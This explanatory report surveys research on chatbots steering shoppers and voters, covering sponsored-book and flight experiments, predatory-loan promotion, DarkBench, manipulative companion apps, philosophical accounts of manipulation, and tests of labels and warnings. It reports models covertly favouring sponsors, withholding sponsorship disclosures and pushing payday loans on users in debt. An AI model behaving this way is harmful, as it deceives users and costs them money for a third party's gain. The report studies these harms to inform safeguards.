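A chatbot can steer shoppers by praising sponsored products and neglecting the alternatives. In a large experiment, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22% when a search engine listed sponsored books first. Labelling the books as sponsored made little clear difference. ChatGPT now carries ads. OpenAI promises that they don't influence its answers, but there is little independent evidence either way.

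### How advice differs from an advertisement

Someone who searches online for a washing machine sees ads among the results and can scroll past them. The same person might tell a chatbot that they have $600, live in a small flat and worry about waking the neighbours. The chatbot can use these details to recommend a sponsored machine and answer any doubts about it. It can also leave out a quieter machine that costs less, and the customer may never learn it exists.

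*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) compares such a chatbot to a human salesperson who can serve millions of people at once. But customers know that a salesperson works for the shop, whereas an assistant like ChatGPT appears to work for the user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a chatbot has no fiduciary duty, the legal duty some advisers have to put their clients' interests first. A chatbot could therefore favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

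### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five recent models.

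| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

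Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot without labels said they noticed any bias.

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. It then described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, though it rarely made things up. But sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random.

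The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Labels may still help, because the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers tested the labels in a separate study a few weeks later, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. About a third kept it, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. But about two-thirds preferred the dollar, which suggests that most had little reason to resist a bad recommendation. People might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a pension.

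A chatbot can influence people's choices even when they notice it steering them. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, an assistant built on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. The researchers had told it not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered them the other way. The steering still influenced the 61% who noticed it, but less strongly.

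Labels also give companies a reason to keep ads inconspicuous. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals. For some, the chatbot worked products into its replies. Most people noticed the brands, but fewer realised they were ads, and about half of those whose replies carried a "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. People found the replies with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than replies with no ads, while labelling the ads made them trust the chatbot less. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain.

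### Auditing the models

Deceptive design, also called dark patterns, leads users into choices that benefit a company at their expense. DarkBench, a test that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, checks chatbots' replies for six such patterns. These are favouring the developer's own products, flattering the user, encouraging longer conversations, claiming human qualities, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarising it.

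The researchers sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other AI models judge the replies. On average, 48% of the replies showed the pattern being tested, and the rate ranged from 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these patterns, so the patterns are probably less common in ordinary use. The models are now out of date, and only the test for favouring the developer's products directly concerns what people buy.

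Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 newer models to act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as a similar unsponsored one, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

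In another test, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed the sponsorship, even though it had been among the least willing to recommend the expensive flight. The researchers found no false statements about either flight's features.

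*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The figure fell to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight. But the user is then telling the model how to choose, which is harder to do when the cheapest option isn't obviously the best.

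Both studies used simulated customers and sponsorship instructions written by researchers. They show how models respond to such instructions, but not how many companies give them.

### A loan for someone in debt

Suppose a woman who is behind on her rent asks a loan-comparison site's chatbot where to borrow $500. A credit union would charge her 28% a year plus a $20 fee, or about $62 in total over six months. A payday lender, which pays the site a commission, would charge $75 for two weeks and another $75 each time she renews. If she renews five times, she will pay $450 in fees and still owe the $500.

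| Type of reply | What the chatbot writes | What she is likely to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | "The credit union costs about $62 over six months. The payday loan costs $75 every two weeks, and we earn a commission on it." | The credit union is much cheaper unless she can repay very quickly |
| Selective truth | "The payday lender charges a flat 15%, while the credit union charges 28% interest." | The payday loan costs about half as much |
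| False claim | "The payday loan will never cost you more than $75." | She can renew it for free |

The second reply contains no false statement, but it misleads her because the 15% covers two weeks and the 28% covers a year. A fact-checker working sentence by sentence would catch only the third reply, although the second could cost her just as much. A "Sponsored" label would show her why the chatbot mentioned the payday lender, but not that the two percentages cover different periods.

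Models will recommend predatory loans when a company asks them to. When the sponsors included predatory lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended one to users in financial trouble in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials. In a similar test by Maier and colleagues, two older OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues counted replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against these loans would have been counted too. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors were rare, but 30 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Even so, most of the replies they counted probably did promote the loans.

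Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) feared that an ad-funded chatbot would steer people who mentioned debt towards predatory lenders. The study didn't measure whether this happens to real borrowers, which remains unknown.

### Charging people different amounts

Personalised pricing means setting a price according to what a company knows about the customer. In January 2025 the FTC reported that firms were selling retailers tools that could use a person's location or browsing history to personalise prices. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a price is personalised. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, reported that volunteers using the grocery service Instacart saw different prices for the same items at the same store, in some cases 23% apart. Instacart said it was testing prices that varied at random,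 not according to personal data, and it stopped the tests that month.

A chatbot can get richer customers to pay more, without changing any price, by recommending expensive products to them more often. On average, the models in Wu and colleagues' flight test recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Maier and colleagues examined this more closely with GPT-3.5, an old model. It recommended the sponsored flight to between 10% and 15% of users with $500, and to about 90% of those with $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. Its recommendations seem to have depended more on what customers could afford than on what the company would earn. That protected poorer customers, but a company could use the same information to work out the most each person would pay.

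### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for some American users of ChatGPT's free version and Go, its cheapest subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By late August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ads were available in 89 countries, that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

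OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, separates them from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the main companies' official positions in May. Microsoft's assistant also showed ads separately from its replies, and Google showed ads in its AI search. Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses.

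ChatGPT's ads are therefore closer to ads beside search results than to the promotional chatbots in the experiments, but they can draw on much more information. OpenAI matches them to the current conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the user's intent over several messages and runs the auction for the ad space.

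SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96% of cases the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer. That is mildly reassuring, though an answer can favour a company without citing its website. The study, by a firm that sells search-marketing tools, also found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode. OpenAI has promised to avoid ads near sensitive topics, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a model can reliably recognise such topics. The 29% figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since someone shopping for vitamins may not be discussing anything sensitive.

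Researchers created 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Users can avoid the ads by paying for a more expensive subscription, but some can't afford one.

None of this shows whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers. A better test would be to ask it the same product questions before and after ads arrive in a country, and see whether the rate at which it recommends advertisers changes more there than in countries without ads. Even that might miss a small bias, or one that OpenAI introduced everywhere at once. OpenAI could also let independent auditors inspect ChatGPT's training and instructions.

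Ads may sway a chatbot's answers if the model can read them, even if nobody tells it to favour sponsors. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that, in a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases, adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test doesn't show that ChatGPT's ads have the same effect, because OpenAI may keep them out of the text its model reads when answering.

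### Agents that do the buying

A shopping agent is an AI system that can search for products and buy one on the user's behalf. It could protect people from some kinds of influence, because it doesn't get tired of comparing products and can ignore a countdown clock. But if the agent secretly favors sponsors, every biased choice becomes a purchase, and the user may never see the alternatives. A person who shops with a chatbot can still reject its recommendation before buying anything.

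Sellers can also influence an agent that has no such preference. In a 2025 experiment, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a simulated online store while varying the products' positions, prices and labels. The agents' choices depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page, although the most favourable position differed between models. The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the store had endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could increase its sales substantially.

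Labels may therefore work better on agents than on people, but only if sellers use them honestly. An agent that trusts a store's endorsement can be misled by a store that sells its endorsements. Advertisers can also reach agents through the servers that agents use to connect to outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies these ads, which the person paying for the product may never see.

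## What makes this kind of influence wrong?

No single theory explains what is wrong with every kind of AI influence described so far. A company can wrong someone by hiding its influence, by leading them into mistakes, or by profiting from their dependence. Influence over voters can also wrong other citizens, including those who never used the chatbot.

Almost everyone condemns outright lies, so harder cases are a better test of the theories:

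- A campaign's chatbot answers voters' questions about a plan to build flats on a car park. Everything it tells them is true, but it mentions only the points in favour.
- A lonely man tells his companion app that he is going to bed. It begs him to stay because it will be miserable without him.
- A woman who thinks the moon landing was faked chats about space with a general-purpose chatbot. It gives her accurate evidence, and she changes her mind. She doesn't know that the company instructed it to talk users out of conspiracy theories.

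| What might be wrong | Campaign bot | Companion | Debunking bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hides its influence | Yes, if voters think it is neutral | No | Partly |
| It causes mistakes | Yes, about what matters most | Yes, by causing misplaced guilt | Not about the moon landing |
| Its maker doesn't care whether it gives good reasons | Depends on the maker | Yes, if trained to prolong chats | Depends on the maker |
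| It leaves the person worse off | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| It takes unfair advantage | Not usually | Yes | No |
| It leads people away from what they would think or do with full information and time | Depends on the voter | Yes, if he would choose to sleep | Not about the moon landing |

### Hiding the influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. For example, journalists had found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure", according to *Online Manipulation* (2019). Such influence can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy, the ability to make choices for their own reasons. In outline, the argument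 is:

1. People choose autonomously only if they can examine what is influencing them.
2. They can't examine an influence that they don't notice and couldn't easily notice.
3. Undermining someone's autonomy is wrong without a strong justification.
4. Hidden influence is therefore wrong without such a justification.

This explains what is wrong with the campaign bot if voters think it is neutral, but not what is wrong with the companion, which pleads with the man openly. The company's motive may be hidden, since the app talks about its own misery while the company wants him to spend more time online. But the pleading would be objectionable even if a banner explained the business model.

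Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that the link between manipulation and reduced autonomy needs evidence. If manipulation only usually reduces autonomy, researchers have to measure how often it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss doubts the link altogether, arguing that manipulation normally leaves people to make their own choices and that autonomous people willingly accept some of it, for instance in romance. One reply is that false information can stop people achieving what they chose. If a voter supports a road scheme because she was falsely told it would shorten her commute, she has made her own choice but may end up with a longer commute.

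### Causing mistakes

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) observes that much of the wrong people do to their friends and loved ones is manipulation. On Noggle's account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure, which can make people act against their own better judgement. On this view, manipulation is bad because the mistakes it leads people to make are bad.

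The theory explains the companion case well, because the man either feels guilty about abandoning software that almost certainly won't miss him or stays up although he thinks he should sleep. It also explains how the campaign bot can mislead voters without telling them anything false, by getting them to focus too much on the benefits of the flats.

The main difficulty is deciding whose standards count. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's own, so Werner (2024) calls it "influencer-centered" in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. On this view, a campaigner who sincerely believes a false rumour isn't manipulating anyone by spreading it. Software may not have any standards to apply. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that theories of this kind suit cases where people use AI to trick others, but don't easily account for manipulation that nobody intended.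 Judging mistakes objectively would avoid both problems, but political opponents often disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Not caring about reasons

In Michael Klenk's theory, manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (Klenk, 2020) argues that social media newsfeeds manipulate people because their influence isn't meant to show users the reasons they have. Klenk first called this carelessness and later changed the term to indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" suggested manipulators were lazy.

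The moral argument draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that we should treat people as capable of reasoning, not as tools. If you want to change someone's mind, you should care whether your method gives them good reasons, whereas a manipulator cares only whether it works. According to Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, what matters for software is what the system optimises for.

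The reward models described earlier choose the reply that seems most likely to change a voter's opinion. On Klenk's view, a campaign bot built this way is manipulative even when it gives voters excellent evidence, because it would have told them a sad story if that had scored higher.

The debunking bot is manipulative if the company chose accurate evidence only because it tested well, but not if the company wanted to give users good reasons. The conversation could be identical in both cases, so it is hard to see why the woman is wronged in only one. But the distinction helps predict what companies will do, since a company that uses facts only because they work will drop them when something else works better.

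### Leaving people worse off

A simpler argument is that it is wrong to make people worse off without a good reason, and some of this influence does that. Fraud clearly does, and so does the companion if the man loses sleep or friends. But the argument barely applies to the campaign bot, because one person's vote hardly ever changes their own life. It also counts in favour of the debunking bot.

Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because manipulating someone for their own good still seems to need an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but persuading her honestly would have been better. Philosophers call such an act "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a real reason against it that other reasons can outweigh.

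*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) broadens the idea of harm to include "process harm", which comes from the way someone is influenced and not from the result. It says deception always involves this harm because deception bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Lies with good results therefore still count as harmful, but this view relies on the same concern for autonomy as the first theory.

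### Taking unfair advantage

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who co-wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, judged fairness by comparing a price with what a competitive market would charge. That works for the boiler salesman who raises his quote in a cold snap, but affection has no market price. For the companion, it is more helpful to start from Robert Goodin's view that we have duties to people who are vulnerable to us:

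1. The man depends on the app for company, and the firm knows this.
2. Having power over someone who depends on you brings a duty to protect their interests.
3. The firm uses his dependence to keep him online for its own benefit.
4. The firm therefore wrongs him.

This is the best explanation of what is wrong with the companion. It shows why pleading with a lonely man is worse than sending the same words to a journalist who is testing the app. It also answers the defence that he is better off with the app, since even the person being exploited can benefit.

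Using someone's weakness isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chess player who attacks a gap in an opponent's defence. The campaign bot exploits voters only if the campaign targets people because they are frightened or confused.

### A stricter standard for AI

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that an AI system's statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think. The statement is manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse in the same conditions. Neither definition depends on literal truth, intention or secrecy.

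Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that new flats will lower rents, and would say 60% after studying all the evidence for a week. If a campaign bot raises her estimate to 70%, it has brought her closer to 60%, even though it argued only one side. If it raises her estimate to 90%, she ends up 30 points from 60% instead of 20, so its replies are deceptive even if every sentence is true. The same replies would help a voter who went from 10% to 90%, because she would end up 30 points from 60% instead of 50.

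The test applies to one question at a time. The debunking bot passes it when the question is about the moon landing, but may fail it when the question is why the bot raised the subject.

Tarsney accepts that this standard is stricter than the one we apply to people. We tolerate a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. People expect this from advertisers, and no person is so much more persuasive than others that subtle deception gives them an overwhelming advantage. AI systems can deceive on a far larger scale and may become much better at it, and people may come to trust them as blindly as drivers trust navigation apps.

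The test may be too broad. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a model that has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user this and links to a forum post. The claim is false, so the reply counts as deceptive, even though it looks like an honest mistake. Many hallucinations would count too. Thormann reserves "strategic deception" for systems with something like a belief that a claim is false and something like a desire for the user to accept it.

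The two definitions are compatible, since Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception in general. Tarsney's definition is better for deciding whether a user has been misled, and Thormann's for judging how dangerous a system might be. Auditors often have only a transcript, which doesn't reveal intent, so *ASSERT* (2026) judges deception by what the system conveys.

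Tarsney's test is also hard to apply. Evaluating even one model directly would take thousands of hours of human work, as Tarsney admits. The test is therefore more useful as a goal for developers than as a rule for courts to enforce.

### The wrong to other voters

These theories don't fully explain what is wrong with the campaign bot, because they consider each voter separately. In an election, citizens make a decision together and are supposed to have an equal say in it.

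AI can make citizens' political influence less equal. People who try to persuade their neighbours have limited time and energy, but AI can persuade huge numbers of people at once, as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) points out. Tarsney adds that a party could gain a significant advantage just by getting a better system a few months before its rival. Newspaper owners and rich donors have always had more influence than other citizens, but AI's influence is harder for opponents to reply to because they can't read a million private conversations the way they can read a newspaper.

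AI can also corrupt public debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding thinks that persuasion in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions the persuader doesn't share. Suppose the campaign bot tells conservatives that the flats will raise property values and tells tenants that the flats will lower prices. The campaign can't believe both, so at least one group is getting an argument the campaign doesn't accept. If the conversations are private, nobody can point out the contradiction or hold the winner to either promise.

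Citizens also need some shared evidence to settle even simple factual disputes. Park and colleagues warn in *AI Deception* that AI could undermine trust and spread false beliefs across society. Fake videos can do this damage without changing anyone's vote. They still wrong voters, just as an official who stuffs ballot boxes wrongs voters even when the extra ballots don't change the result.

The debunking bot strengthens the public's shared body of evidence, but it also gives one company the power to decide which beliefs to remove from millions of people. That power is easier to accept when the bot targets the belief that the moon landing was faked than when it targets a disputed claim about immigration.

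### Who is responsible?

Fraudsters are plainly responsible for what they do with a model, but blame is harder to assign when nobody meant to deceive. Tarsney gives the example of a campaign that uses a model to write individual text messages, some of which are misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

One solution is to blame people for not taking enough care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can be a manipulator just by aiming to get someone to do something and being reckless about how. A company meets that standard if it trains an AI companion to prolong conversations and never checks how the companion does this. Researchers have now published an audit of manipulative farewells, so a companion company would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have known about them.

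The deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product, often deserves most of the blame for such behaviour because it writes the system prompt and usually benefits from the result. The developer that trained the model is also responsible for problems it could have foreseen and prevented. Blaming one doesn't mean blaming the other less, so a fraudster's guilt doesn't excuse a developer that ignored warnings.

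Users can play a part in their own deception. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) discusses this using Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", the subtle, everyday kind that people come to accept. The lonely man may know that his companion is software and still enjoy treating it as a friend. That doesn't make him responsible for what the company does with his attachment.

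### Do disclosure and consent make it acceptable?

Disclosure solves much of the problem if the wrong lies in hiding the influence, but it does less about the other wrongs. A notice saying "This app is designed to keep you chatting" wouldn't stop the company from exploiting the man's loneliness. *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (Klenk, 2024) defends a view on which disclosure can itself be manipulative. For example, a company might admit to a small bias so that users will trust it about a larger one.

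Disclosure would remove most of the objection to the debunking bot with little loss of persuasiveness, since warnings made no clear difference in the experiments on conspiracy theories. The company therefore has little excuse for secrecy.

Consent can make pressure acceptable, as when someone asks a chatbot to nag them about taking their medicine. But many medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid, and the same reasoning applies to the companion app. The man accepted the app's terms before he became attached to it. Asking him again now wouldn't settle whether his consent is valid if the app's pleading makes it hard for him to refuse.

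A voter who agrees to talk to a campaign bot consents only for herself. Other citizens haven't agreed to let the campaign have more influence than they have.

### Is it paternalistic to protect vulnerable people?

Critics say that protecting vulnerable users is paternalistic because it interferes with adults' choices for their own good, as if they couldn't run their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint by Sarah Skwire about a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggests that they call sales practices manipulative because they think consumers' choices are irrational. Experts who can't imagine wanting an AI girlfriend could make the same mistake about people who do.

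A rule against pleading restricts the company, not the user. The man had already decided to go to bed, and the rule helps him do it. Tarsney's standard also avoids imposing an expert's values, because it depends on what the person would endorse on reflection. A chatbot that concealed a vaccine's side effects to encourage vaccination would fail this standard even if the cause were good. Tarsney opposes letting AI systems behave paternalistically because in practice they would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

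This reply wouldn't justify banning companion apps, because some people would still want to use them after careful thought. It also works less well for people with severe cognitive impairment or psychosis, since more information and time might not help them. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a chatbot, had lasting damage from a stroke. Protecting someone in his position may mean overriding what he wants at the time. Doing so is paternalistic, but much easier to justify than overriding the choices of an adult who understands what the chatbot is.

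## Which measures reduce the harm?

Telling people what a chatbot's instructions are can halve its effect on their political opinions, while telling them only that it is an AI makes almost no difference. There is much less evidence for most other measures, including companies' safeguards and the new laws, because many are recent and few people have measured the harm before and after they were introduced.

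### Labels that say "AI"

Requiring labels on AI-written text may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, even though 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

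Older readers responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human-expert label. A labelling law might have a smaller effect on them, because ordinary unlabelled text doesn't claim to come from an expert.

In several earlier experiments described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people did give a message or its source lower ratings when they knew AI was involved. But lower ratings don't necessarily mean the message changed fewer minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites evidence that disclosure changes how people judge AI content more readily than what they select or share.

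Labels on chatbots do no better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved their views 12.6 points without a label, and 13.1 points with a card and a permanent banner identifying it as AI. The label added no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. A label might be more useful on a phone call or in a video feed, where people often can't tell that something is AI.

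### Warnings about motive

A third group in that experiment saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign's methods. A campaign therefore has good reason not to disclose its instructions unless the law requires it to, and a dishonest one could disclose false instructions.

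Warning people that chatbots may try to manipulate them can make them less easily persuaded, even if the warning doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue as well made no clear difference. The warnings had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

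The 48% figure may overstate the warnings' effect. They reduced the shift by 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without them. The two calculations probably give different weight to topics with small and large shifts. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is a safer estimate.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether telling people that a chatbot is politically biased makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.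 ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view.

| What people learned first | Tested by | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote this text | Gallegos and colleagues | None found |
| You are talking to an AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | None found |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None found |
| This AI's training favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% lower |
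| The same, with its maker's political ties | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% lower |
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% lower |
| This chatbot's aim and instructions | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | About 50% lower |

People seem to resist when they learn that somebody may have a motive. The general bias notice, which failed, said that AI systems could be biased despite their designers' efforts and called them "helpful tools". The experiments also used different topics and models, so the wording may not fully explain the results.

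Warnings made no clear difference in the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, perhaps because people can check a fact whatever the chatbot's motive.

These warnings can also make people less likely to accept good arguments. Without a warning, 34% of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician could exploit this by telling supporters that every chatbot is biased against them, which would make their mistaken beliefs harder to correct.

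Each of these warnings came just before a single conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. The effect of a lesson might last longer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a model in training for 15 minutes, which made them less susceptible to AI persuasion. The improvement didn't seem to come from lower trust or from greater self-reported knowledge of AI.

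Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the "Sponsored" labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Labels reduced the effect of deepfakes, but about half of the people who watched a labeled fake confession still relied on it.

### What companies test

Before the American midterms, Anthropic gave two Claude models 600 requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is about one failure. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried to set up an influence operation step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

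The lower scores matter more, because a propagandist can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors accounts for abuse, so this is only a rough guide.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence operation without human direction. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half with safeguards off. This comparison is better evidence than a pass rate because it shows what the safeguards prevented in the test, but the safeguards can't stop someone who runs an open model instead.

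OpenAI bans political advertising on ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messaging. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT gives American voters information from Democracy Works, a non-partisan group that checks registration rules and polling places with election officials. If someone asks for a picture of election interference, the result looks like a cartoon instead of a photograph.

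These are sensible precautions, but neither company has reported a measured fall in the number of voters deceived. A staggered launch would provide better evidence. If OpenAI had introduced the voting information in half the states first, researchers could have compared how often ChatGPT gave voters the wrong deadline in each half.

### Marking where an image came from

OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to the files of images made with its tools, using a standard called C2PA. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself, which can survive a screenshot. A public website checks images for both.

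Finding a mark is good evidence that OpenAI's tools made the image, but the lack of one shows little, because the image may have come from another company's model or an open one. The marks may be more useful to social media platforms, which could check for them automatically before recommending a picture to millions of people. Some cameras also use C2PA to sign genuine photographs, which could help answer a politician who calls a real picture fake.

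### Children, crises and companion apps

Restrictions on under-18s, such as Character.AI's, work only if the company can tell how old its users are. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour so that it could apply stricter settings to likely minors. Such systems misjudge some users' ages, so some children get the adult settings and some adults have to prove their age. A child who loses access to one chatbot may also move to another with fewer safeguards.

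OpenAI has also worked on ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis. In October 2025 it reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave good replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good reply. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how such replies affected the people who received them.

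The evidence is better for removing the manipulation itself. In the experiments described earlier, people left more readily after a friendly goodbye and were more willing to repair a relationship after talking to a less flattering chatbot. But companies have a commercial reason to resist both changes.

### Audits by outsiders

Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's permission by sending it questions and recording the answers. The Dutch data protection authority did this and found that chatbots were steering most voters towards two parties.

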